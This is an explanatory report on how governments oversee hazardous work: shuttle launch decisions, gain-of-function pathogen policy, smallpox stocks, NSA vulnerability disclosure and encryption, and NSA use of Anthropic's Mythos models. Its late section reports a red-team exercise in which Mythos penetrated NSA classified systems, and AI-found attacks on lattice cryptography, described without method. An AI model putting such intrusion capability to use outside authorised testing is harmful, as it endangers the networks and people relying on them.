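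The empty seats also affected the board's access to information. Some department officials argued that they did not have to answer certain requests because the board lacked a quorum. The board replied that its right to information did not depend on one. But if officials act on their view, a president can keep information from the board without changing the law, by not nominating anyone.

The department is making a more direct change to another panel, the citizens' board that advises on the clean-up at Hanford. For over thirty years, local groups, tribes and unions nominated their own representatives. Now the White House will choose 20 members from 25 applicants, according to Cary's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford*. The department calls this modernisation and says it will give more weight to people who live near the site. One watchdog group that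 had a seat calls it a power grab.

### The launch of Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between the booster's segments. Forecasters expected freezing weather, which would make the rubber stiff and slow to seal. The coldest previous launch, with the seals at 53°F (12°C), had the worst gas leak past them, and the engineers wanted to wait until the seals were at least that warm.

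Thiokol gave this advice in a telephone conference with managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who were responsible for the boosters. The managers argued that the link with cold looked weak because gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Another, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

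Thiokol's team asked to talk privately for a few minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections. The most senior executive present then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and the company told NASA it now recommended launching. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

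Normally, a contractor had to show NASA that its equipment was ready to fly. Boisjoly later testified that on that night the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was *not* safe. This reversal of the burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, because whoever has to prove the case is likely to lose. The evidence was also stronger than it looked, because the engineers had focused on flights with damaged seals and left out most of the others. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for President Reagan, counted all the flights and found damage after every launch below 61°F but after only four of the 21 warmer ones.

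The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. The NASA officials with the final say never heard about the objection. Nobody thought to invite a safety specialist to the conference, and Marshall's safety staff in any case worked under the managers whose projects they checked.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan traces NASA's decision back to the shuttle's second flight in 1981. After that flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design did not allow for. They studied the damage, calculated that the seal still had a safety margin, and accepted the risk. They did the same when later flights showed worse damage, and each successful flight seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to accept a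 departure from the design as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. She rejects the popular view that NASA's managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

By her account, the managers largely followed NASA's rules, which required numbers, and the engineers had few. If she is right, replacing ambitious managers with selfless ones would not have been enough. An outsider who had not approved the earlier flights might have asked why gas was reaching the seals at all.

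### Columbia and the independent authority

After *Challenger*, NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. This gave safety staff more senior representation, but the shuttle programme and the NASA centres still paid for most of them, so their managers could decide how much checking to fund.

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures from military satellites or telescopes to see the damage, but mission managers did not pursue the request. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing its seven crew members. Foam was never supposed to come off the tank, yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that it had done so on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. The investigators saw the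 same pattern Vaughan had described and the same reversed burden of proof, because engineers needed evidence of danger to get the pictures that might have provided it.

They also described strong pressure to keep to the schedule. NASA had promised to complete a major stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down the seconds.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's engineering standards and alone decide whether to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so that managers could not redefine foam loss as routine. It would separately verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. As proposed, it met all four tests better than anything NASA had tried before.

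NASA adopted part of this, making the safety judgement more independent of each project but keeping the final decision inside the agency. It first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who appointed specialists to rule on particular technical subjects. In 2006 it moved much of the authority to the engineering departments at its centres, with parallel lines of authority for safety and crew health. People who hold this authority do not depend on a project for their pay, and they must agree before the project accepts a remaining safety risk. If they object, the dispute goes up through the agency and can reach the administrator, who is also responsible for getting missions launched.

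### When one government punishes another

Someone also has to impose consequences on a public body that ignores its overseers. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how well public and private facilities in the United States obeyed two environmental laws. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. The study adjusted for factors such as size, past violations and local income.

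| What Konisky and Teodoro measured | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of clean-air rules | 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent breach of clean-air rules | 20% more likely |
| Breaches of drinking-water health standards | 14% more |
| Failures to test or report water quality | 29% more |
| Fine after a clean-air breach | 20% less likely |
| Any punitive measure after a clean-air breach | 1% less likely (not statistically significant) |
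| Formal action after a drinking-water breach | 3% less likely (not statistically significant) |

The differences in clean-air violations are small in absolute terms, about one percentage point each. The gap in testing and reporting may be the best evidence about management, because a utility can have dirty source water through no fault of its own but has little excuse for failing to test it. The evidence on penalties is weaker because only the result for fines is statistically significant. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean-air comparison to all types of large facility, the public ones still appeared to comply less, but the difference was no longer significant.

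They attribute the pattern to differences in how compliance and punishment affect companies and public agencies. A company can often raise its prices to pay for a new filter, while a public manager may have to persuade politicians to raise taxes or charges. A fine on a public agency falls on the same public that the regulator is trying to protect, and a regulator can hardly threaten to shut down the US Navy. Politicians are also more likely to rescue a public agency. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then obtained an exemption from Congress.

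Other explanations are possible, since public hospitals and utilities may serve places that private firms avoid. Konisky himself warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Routine pollution violations also differ greatly from decisions about catastrophic hazards.

Still, the findings weaken the premise that public bodies can be held to account for their release decisions. States find it hard to punish themselves, and at Rocky Flats prosecutors charged the contractor but nobody at the department that supervised it. A government can at least fine a contractor, but where the state operates a hazardous technology itself, penalties afterwards are likely to be weak, so the power to stop the work beforehand matters more.

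### An overseer with nothing to gain

An overseer with that power may use it too often. If it shares the blame for a disaster but gets no credit for a success, it has reason to refuse anything with the slightest risk. The more completely a government separates safety from results, the stronger this incentive becomes.

Critics of the NRC say this is what happened to nuclear power. In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump accused the agency of guarding against the most remote risks while ignoring the harm caused by its caution, and set deadlines for its licensing decisions. Congress had complained more mildly in 2024, when it told the NRC to add to its mission statement that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. It is hard to tell from the number of reactors built how much the NRC was to blame, because utilities cancelled dozens of orders in the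 1970s and 1980s as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. They would probably have cancelled many of those orders under a more lenient regulator too.

Making the overseer responsible for output would bring back the Atomic Energy Commission's problem. An agency could instead let the overseer refuse and let a named senior official overrule it openly. NASA did this in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after *Columbia*. Its chief engineer and its head of safety voted against launching because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the space station until a rescue, and that further delay would create pressure to rush later flights. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, because they accepted that the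 crew could shelter on the station.

The flight succeeded, but as with Brookhaven's collider, that shows little about whether the decision was right. Unlike the officials who launched *Challenger*, Griffin had heard the objection and had to give his reasons. Requiring decision-makers to hear objections and give reasons suits a hazard with a fallback, such as a space station where the crew can wait, but it offers less protection when they are deciding whether to publish something that can't be taken back.

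## Public control of dangerous pathogen research

In 2011 two teams of virologists submitted papers on altered forms of H5N1 bird flu. Each team had changed the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people in flu experiments. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The US government had helped fund both projects, and it now had to advise on whether to publish the results, which could not be made secret again after publication.

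### Two votes on bird flu

Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin. Nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. The experiments showed that it could, which meant it might one day cause a pandemic. But the papers contained details that could help someone make such a virus.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of experts that advises the US government, reviewed the papers that autumn. In December it recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the main findings but leave out the details that would allow others to repeat the work. The journals had no legal obligation to follow this advice.

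The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research, and on 30 December three of its senior officials, including the director, Francis Collins, defended it in a newspaper article headlined "A flu risk worth taking". In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) argues that other virologists then felt unable to object. He is a committed critic of such experiments, but the officials were not neutral either.

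In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause similar experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Fouchier and Kawaoka both took part in a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in February. The participants preferred publishing the full papers after a delay to publishing censored versions quickly. The two researchers also presented new data and clarified their findings, and afterwards revised their manuscripts.

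The US board met again in private on 29 and 30 March to consider the new versions. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections. The majority added that Fouchier should not include further information that would let someone build a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals.

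Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this result. Being on the losing side may have colored his view, but NIH did both run the board's office and fund the research. The board was therefore no more separate from the sponsor than Brookhaven's reviewers were.

The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. The Dutch government had told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper abroad, and it granted one later that month. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

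### The case for redaction

The board's members disagreed about how dangerous Fouchier's viruses were. The majority thought his mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread between ferrets through the air. The minority thought the altered viruses seemed as lethal as the original strain, and that the paper would help someone misuse them in the near future. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team had used milder strains.

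They also disagreed about how useful the details would be. The majority hoped that health officials could look for the same mutations in birds and other animals, and use them to choose which vaccines to stockpile. Kawaoka told reporters that his team had shown that circulating viruses needed very few changes to spread this way, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, and that watching for the laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones. They also argued that existing surveillance was too slow to spot a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

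There was also a diplomatic reason to publish. Flu experts depend on other countries to share virus samples, and those countries might stop cooperating if the United States appeared to be withholding useful health information. The minority accepted that cooperation mattered but doubted that this paper would bring much benefit soon.

The December advice to redact also made most sense if vaccine researchers and health officials could still get the missing details, but no system existed for giving them controlled access. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, store the details securely and settle legal questions in several countries. Both the majority and the minority said such a system was badly needed. Without one, the journals could give the details to everyone or to almost no one, and redaction would have kept them from many of the people best able to use them to protect the public.

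Anthropic could restrict its Mythos Preview model to selected partners because it controlled the computers that ran it. A scientific method is much harder to restrict, since any recipient can write it down and pass it on.

The board also concluded that funders should look for such dangers before and during the research, because by the time a manuscript was finished, the altered virus existed, several people knew how to make it, and the authors expected to publish. The government had issued a similar policy the day before the board's second vote. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the policy required federal agencies to review the risks of their research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins.

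### Controlling research by paying for it

The American rules that followed have mainly concerned *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or stronger traits. Most such research is harmless. The dispute is about the small part that could make a pathogen more lethal, more contagious or harder to treat.

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous. Accidents at its own laboratories had added to the concern. That June, for example, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing they were dead. The government asked privately funded scientists to join the pause but did not require them to.

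The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a review framework. A funding agency had to send HHS any proposal that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A panel then weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation, which the agency could reject.

By January 2023 the panel had reviewed three proposals, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that HHS had never explained how likely an outcome had to be before an agency should "reasonably" anticipate it. Agencies could therefore interpret the word differently, and HHS could not be sure it was being sent every project it should review. The small number of proposals may also reflect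 how few scientists wanted to do such work.

Outsiders could not check the panel's judgement either, because hardly any forum, in Bovens's sense, knew enough to question it. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reports that the panel met in secret and that only the NSABB and a few members of Congress knew who was on it. GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS disclose the reviewers' expertise and how they applied their criteria, but GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) records that HHS had still not done so by December 2025.

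In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy, to take effect a year later. It combined the review of dangerous pathogens with the older rules on research that others could misuse. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus for being clearer. He regretted, however, that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

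President Trump ordered a replacement for the policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start. His executive order also required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the new policy was ready, and NIH did so in June. The new rules were due within months, but Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed by September without any being issued.

### The policy of July 2026

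The White House approved the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce one of seven dangerous outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or more contagious, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Wain-Hobson concludes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

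Agencies may still fund research that only might produce such an outcome, but a new review body must examine it first. The scientist must first declare in writing whether the project falls under the policy. If it might, the scientist's institution helps write a full assessment of the risks and benefits and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous. The review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and the funding agency decides.

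This process still depends on scientists to recognise the danger in their own proposals, much as the 2017 framework depended on agencies to recognise it. The new body can audit up to a quarter of declarations that a project poses no such danger. Scientists whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they don't, they and their institutions can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

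The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, with sensitive details removed. This is an improvement on the secretive 2017 panel. The body must also provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not say whether the names will be public. The policy calls it an "independent third-party review body", but the agencies that fund the research set it up, and its members may be government officials. It has no power to stop a project.

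*Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M's Bush School, proposed an agency outside every department that funds, conducts or promotes life-science research. Bills introduced in the U.S. Congress in March 2025 would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, and high-risk projects would need its approval to receive federal funding.

| Rule | Who decides | Published reasons | Privately funded work |
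|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | The White House and funding agencies | General reasons for the pause | Voluntary |
| 2017 framework | The funding agency, after advice from an HHS panel | None for individual projects | Not covered |
| 2024 policy | The funding agency, after review by the institution and, for the riskiest work, a department | No detailed public account of risky projects | Generally not covered |
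| May 2025 order | The White House orders a suspension and agencies apply it | General reasons in the order | Not suspended, but the order asked for a plan |
| July 2026 policy | The funding agency, after advice from the new review body | Annual report on recommendations | Institutions with federal life-sciences funding must report it, and others may volunteer |

A university with federal life-sciences funding must now tell its main funding agency each year about any dangerous research that someone else pays for. The agency treats these reports as confidential business information where appropriate. A company that takes no federal money does not have to report anything under the policy. The White House acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop all such research, and has asked officials to study the options.

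The Federal Select Agent Program covers private laboratories as well as public ones. It regulates who may hold, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins, whoever funds the work. But the list can lag behind new diseases. Officials told GAO that adding a new virus such as the one that causes COVID-19 would burden the clinics trying to diagnose and treat it. In an emergency, the law lets officials waive the requirements for up to 60 days. The government could close its own laboratory at Fort Detrick at once, but it has much less control over a firm experimenting with an unlisted pathogen.

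The 2026 policy gives the government little direct power over publication. It lets funders require scientists to warn journals before submitting a paper, and suggests that editors consider a stricter review. It also leaves purely computational research outside the ban unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved, so a scientist may use an AI model to design a dangerous organism but may not use federal money to make it. The government now largely makes its decision when scientists apply for a grant, rather than when they have finished a paper. Refusing the grant prevents the dangerous result from being produced, but also means losing whatever the experiment might have taught.

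The benefits lost by restricting this research are hard to measure. GAO found in 2026 that scientists had learned from gain-of-function research how pathogens infect people and spread, but that experts disagreed about how far it had led directly to vaccines and treatments. The American Society for Microbiology (2026) warns that the new policy's broad categories could hinder responses to future outbreaks. Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls, thought agencies could make the policy anything from too permissive to too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

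NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects flagged under the 2025 order paused until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. It gives them 90 days to set up the body, which ended on 18 October, and 120 days to issue the guidance, which ended on 17 November, although another passage allows 180 days for the guidance. The government had apparently announced neither by late November. By then the temporary suspension had lasted about a year and a half, and research that might have passed review was still waiting because no working body existed to decide which projects should resume.

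### Keeping smallpox

Governments have kept the smallpox virus, *variola*, for decades without releasing it. The disease killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. Its last known victim was Janet Parker, a medical photographer who caught it in 1978 while working above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England. The WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980 and persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over.

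Since the mid-1980s, WHO has authorised only two collections of smallpox virus. One is at the CDC in Atlanta, and the other moved in 1994 from Moscow to Vector, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia. An international committee reviews every proposed experiment with the live virus, WHO must approve the work before it begins, and WHO inspectors visit both sites. The American funding agencies still have no outside body reviewing their plans in this way.

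However, the WHO cannot force either government to obey. The system depends on both governments choosing to comply and knowing what their own laboratories contain. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after defecting that the Soviet Union had secretly produced smallpox as a weapon while it supported eradication. According to GAO, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration found vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room, outside any secure repository, in July 2014.

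A WHO committee originally wanted the virus destroyed by the end of 1993, once scientists had recorded its genetic sequence. Member states then moved the date to 1995, 1999 and 2002. Since 2002 they have allowed the two laboratories to keep the virus for further research. They have repeatedly agreed that it should eventually be destroyed but have not set a new date.

Supporters of keeping the smallpox virus wanted to test drugs and vaccines against the virus itself in case the disease returned. This research helped scientists develop two antiviral drugs, which American regulators approved in 2018 and 2021. Opponents argued that an accident or theft at either of the two laboratories holding the virus could bring back a disease that no longer existed in nature, and that scientists already had effective vaccines.

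The delays continued because destroying the smallpox virus seemed irreversible. With most dangerous technologies, waiting preserves the option of release, but here it meant keeping the virus. Keeping it a little longer looked prudent at every meeting, since there was always another useful experiment to finish and the risk in any one year seemed small. But those small risks accumulate, and a body that considers only the next few years may keep something dangerous indefinitely without ever deciding to do so.

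While governments argued about the vials of smallpox, scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, partly so that they could destroy the virus without losing knowledge of it. This made its destruction less final than it had once seemed. In 2017 a Canadian team revealed that it had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments bought from a commercial supplier. Tonix, an American drug company, had funded the work in the hope of developing a safer vaccine. The WHO forbids laboratories to make smallpox this way, but guarding the two buildings that hold the vials cannot stop someone who has the published sequence and the necessary skill.

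## When the agency that decides also uses the capability

The officials who ruled on the bird flu papers had no use for the virus, but a secret way to break a code or enter a computer helps an intelligence agency do its job. The US National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts and decodes foreign communications. It also protects the government's communications and helps decide whether to tell others about weaknesses it has found.

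The NSA's conflict of interest is the opposite of a commercial developer's. The agency gains intelligence by withholding vulnerabilities, and the harm falls on people who get hacked because nobody warned them. The conflict is only partial because the NSA also has to defend military networks, which often use the same software and encryption as everyone else.

### Restraining academic cryptography

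Until the 1970s, governments did most serious work on codes in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The next year three researchers at MIT invented RSA, a practical public-key system that is still widely used.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the main professional society for electrical engineers. He warned that scientists who presented cryptography papers at international meetings might be breaking arms export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. Hellman took a university lawyer's advice and presented his students' papers himself at a conference that autumn, because Stanford could defend a professor more easily than a student.

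In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications at the NSA's request. One was for an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other was for a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. The government lifted both orders within months, after public protests. That year the Justice Department's lawyers also concluded that the government could not constitutionally use the arms-export rules to stop private scientists from publishing ideas about cryptography.

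In a 1979 speech, Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director from 1977 to 1981, tried to persuade scientists that open research could do two kinds of damage. A paper might show foreign governments that their codes were weak, so they would switch to codes the NSA could not read. It might also reveal weaknesses in codes that Americans relied on. Inman could not give convincing examples of this damage without revealing which codes his agency could break, so scientists had to take his word for it. He was also interested in legal powers like those over nuclear Restricted Data.

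In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency would reply promptly, explaining any objection as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could ask an advisory committee for its opinion and then publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought restraints would weaken the protection of private data.

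Some authors did submit papers, but the arrangement faded during the 1980s. It had no penalties, it did not cover the growing number of cryptographers abroad, and businesses increasingly wanted strong encryption. It also needed everyone who saw a paper to cooperate. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Xerox researcher Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But a reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

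Secrecy could not have kept public-key cryptography from the world for long. In 1973, a mathematician at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, devised essentially the same system as RSA. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but academics discovered it independently in 1977.

In 1974, researchers at IBM discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, while designing what became the government's Data Encryption Standard. They kept it secret at the NSA's request, and academics did not publish the method until about 1990. The NSA helped make the standard resistant to this attack, which others might discover, so its users were safer than they knew. But the agency also pressed for a shorter key, which made it easier to break the cipher by trying every possible key. The NSA had more computing power for this than almost anyone else.

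### Whether to report a software flaw

The government has a formal procedure for a similar conflict over software. If the NSA finds a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, it can report the flaw so that the maker can fix it, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* is how the government chooses. An "equity" here means an agency's stake in the decision. The White House published the current form of the rules in November 2017:

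1. An agency that learns of a qualifying flaw notifies the process's secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret.
2. The secretariat tells the other members within one business day. Any member with a stake then has five business days to agree or object.
3. If a member objects, the agencies have seven business days to try to reach agreement.
4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can take the dispute to more senior officials in the National Security Council system.
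5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency normally tells the maker within seven business days. If it is to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders every year.

The board has members from the CIA, the White House budget office, the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. The NSA is one of the Defense Department's representatives, and a White House official directs the process. The Commerce and Treasury departments have reason to speak for businesses that might be attacked, but nobody on the board comes from outside the government.

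Members weigh the case for disclosing a flaw against its value for intelligence, police work and military operations. The case for disclosure depends on how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, whether the maker could fix it and whether users would install the fix. Members also consider whether another method would do the same job as the flaw, and how American companies and relations with other countries would suffer or benefit if people learned that the government had known about it.

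Some flaws never go through this review. Sensitive operations and agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can restrict what an agency may disclose. The agency reports these cases directly to the board's chair, and the other members don't get a vote. Purchases could avoid review even before the 2017 rules. In 2016 the FBI paid outsiders for a tool to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It said it had no flaw to submit because it had not bought the technical details.

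The published figures are too incomplete to show how often the government keeps flaws secret. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and that affected products made or used in the United States. Makers had already fixed some of the rest. But the percentage counts all flaws equally, however serious, and the other 9% may have included the most valuable ones. In the first annual count under a later reporting law, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. It had kept ten of these secret in earlier years, so the yearly reviews do sometimes change a decision. The government did not publish the number it was still keeping secret.

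### EternalBlue and the cost of a leak

For several years the NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and exploited it with a tool called EternalBlue. When the agency learned that someone had probably stolen the tool, it warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May other attackers used it in WannaCry, malicious software that locked hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a June attack that also used EternalBlue, caused about $10 billion in damage.

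Microsoft blamed governments for stockpiling flaws, and the WannaCry episode does show that an agency that withholds a flaw relies on being able to keep it secret. Earlier disclosure would have given people years to update their computers. But the victims had almost two months to install the fix, and many didn't. Disclosure also helps attackers, who can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs, so its benefit depends on how quickly users install the fix.

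The bet also depends on how soon someone else will find the flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, of the RAND Corporation, studied more than 200 previously secret flaws and the tools that exploited them in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They estimated that outsiders publicly disclosed about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. At that rate, the chance that a flaw stays out of public view for three years is

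0.943³ ≈ 84%

This is probably too optimistic for the defender, because a foreign spy who finds the same flaw would not announce it. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50%, the chance would fall to 0.5³, or 12.5%. The 50% rate is only an illustration, but any large increase would make keeping a flaw secret less useful to the NSA and more dangerous to everyone else.

The 2017 rules are designed for a manageable flow of flaws. They require agencies to discuss disputed cases and the board to meet monthly, and they have no separate track for an AI model that finds flaws in bulk. A backlog would keep flaws secret without anyone deciding to, because each one stays undisclosed until it is reviewed. The rules also cover only flaws that reach the government, so an AI company that finds a flaw can report it directly to the software's maker.

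### The NSA as a user of Mythos

The NSA obtained Anthropic's Mythos models while the company was keeping them from the public. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, current and former officials told the *New York Times* that the agency was using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to assess how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It's unclear whether flaws the NSA finds this way go through the equities process.

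The NSA's use of Mythos depended on decisions made outside the agency. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models. Two people told Defense One that some NSA analysts had learned they would lose access to Mythos 5 (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. A US official told a journalist at *The Economist* that the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had also lost access. The red teams had received access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected partners. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

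Secret work is hard for outsiders to judge even when they are briefed on it. The same month, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The remark spread widely online. Defense One reports that a US official then told *The Economist* that Warner had misunderstood and that Rudd had been describing a red-team exercise. Warner's committee is one of the few bodies entitled to question the NSA about such matters, yet the public got two conflicting accounts and could not check either.

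Under an executive order from June, the NSA's director also determines, after consulting other offices, which AI systems are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order forbids the government from turning this into a licensing system, so the director cannot veto a release.

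A related directive told intelligence and defence agencies to obtain the most advanced models for their staff without delay. "We want access to all the models," said Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, according to Defense One. He did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. Early access could help the NSA warn others about a dangerous model. It could also give the agency a month to use the model's abilities before most defenders had them, and the same director would have decided that the model qualified.

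### The lattice papers

In late 2026 AI began to threaten encryption itself, not just the software around it. On 30 November Anthropic published papers reporting that unreleased Claude models had found attacks on the mathematics behind two new encryption standards. The standards belong to *post-quantum cryptography*, which is meant to resist the powerful quantum computers that engineers hope to build. They rely on the difficulty of finding particular points in *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

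Anthropic showed the results to the US government and to outside cryptographers before publishing them. The cryptographers, who call themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group, noted that the new method would need far more computing power than known attacks that are already impractical, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). Anthropic agreed that the work had no practical consequences for today's security systems, but thought it should lower long-term confidence in this kind of lattice. Other researchers could read the papers and judge for themselves.

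### Two statements on one day

On 2 December the NSA announced that several AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It called these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. It urged everyone who runs or supplies the government's classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

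The same day, the NSA issued a joint statement with the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and the National Cyber Director's office. They said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption now in use.

Both statements can be true, because a method might be too expensive to use widely today and still become dangerous before organisations finish replacing their equipment. The NSA was also addressing mainly the operators of the most sensitive networks, whose secrets may need protection for decades. It said adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

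But outsiders could not check how well the reassurance matched the warning, because the agencies did not identify the companies or the weak algorithms. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The NSA's advice is consistent with the official's account, since it still directs organisations to the lattice-based standards.

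*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told operators of sensitive networks to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies widely use. The agency did not claim that anyone had broken or weakened these methods. For systems that cannot yet switch, it suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit key, as a stopgap.

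OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other large technology companies publicly backed the advice, according to Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). One of them, Cloudflare, handles traffic for many websites. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that the company had received a briefing, called the matter "a big deal" and said he could not give all the details yet.

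### A request to pause

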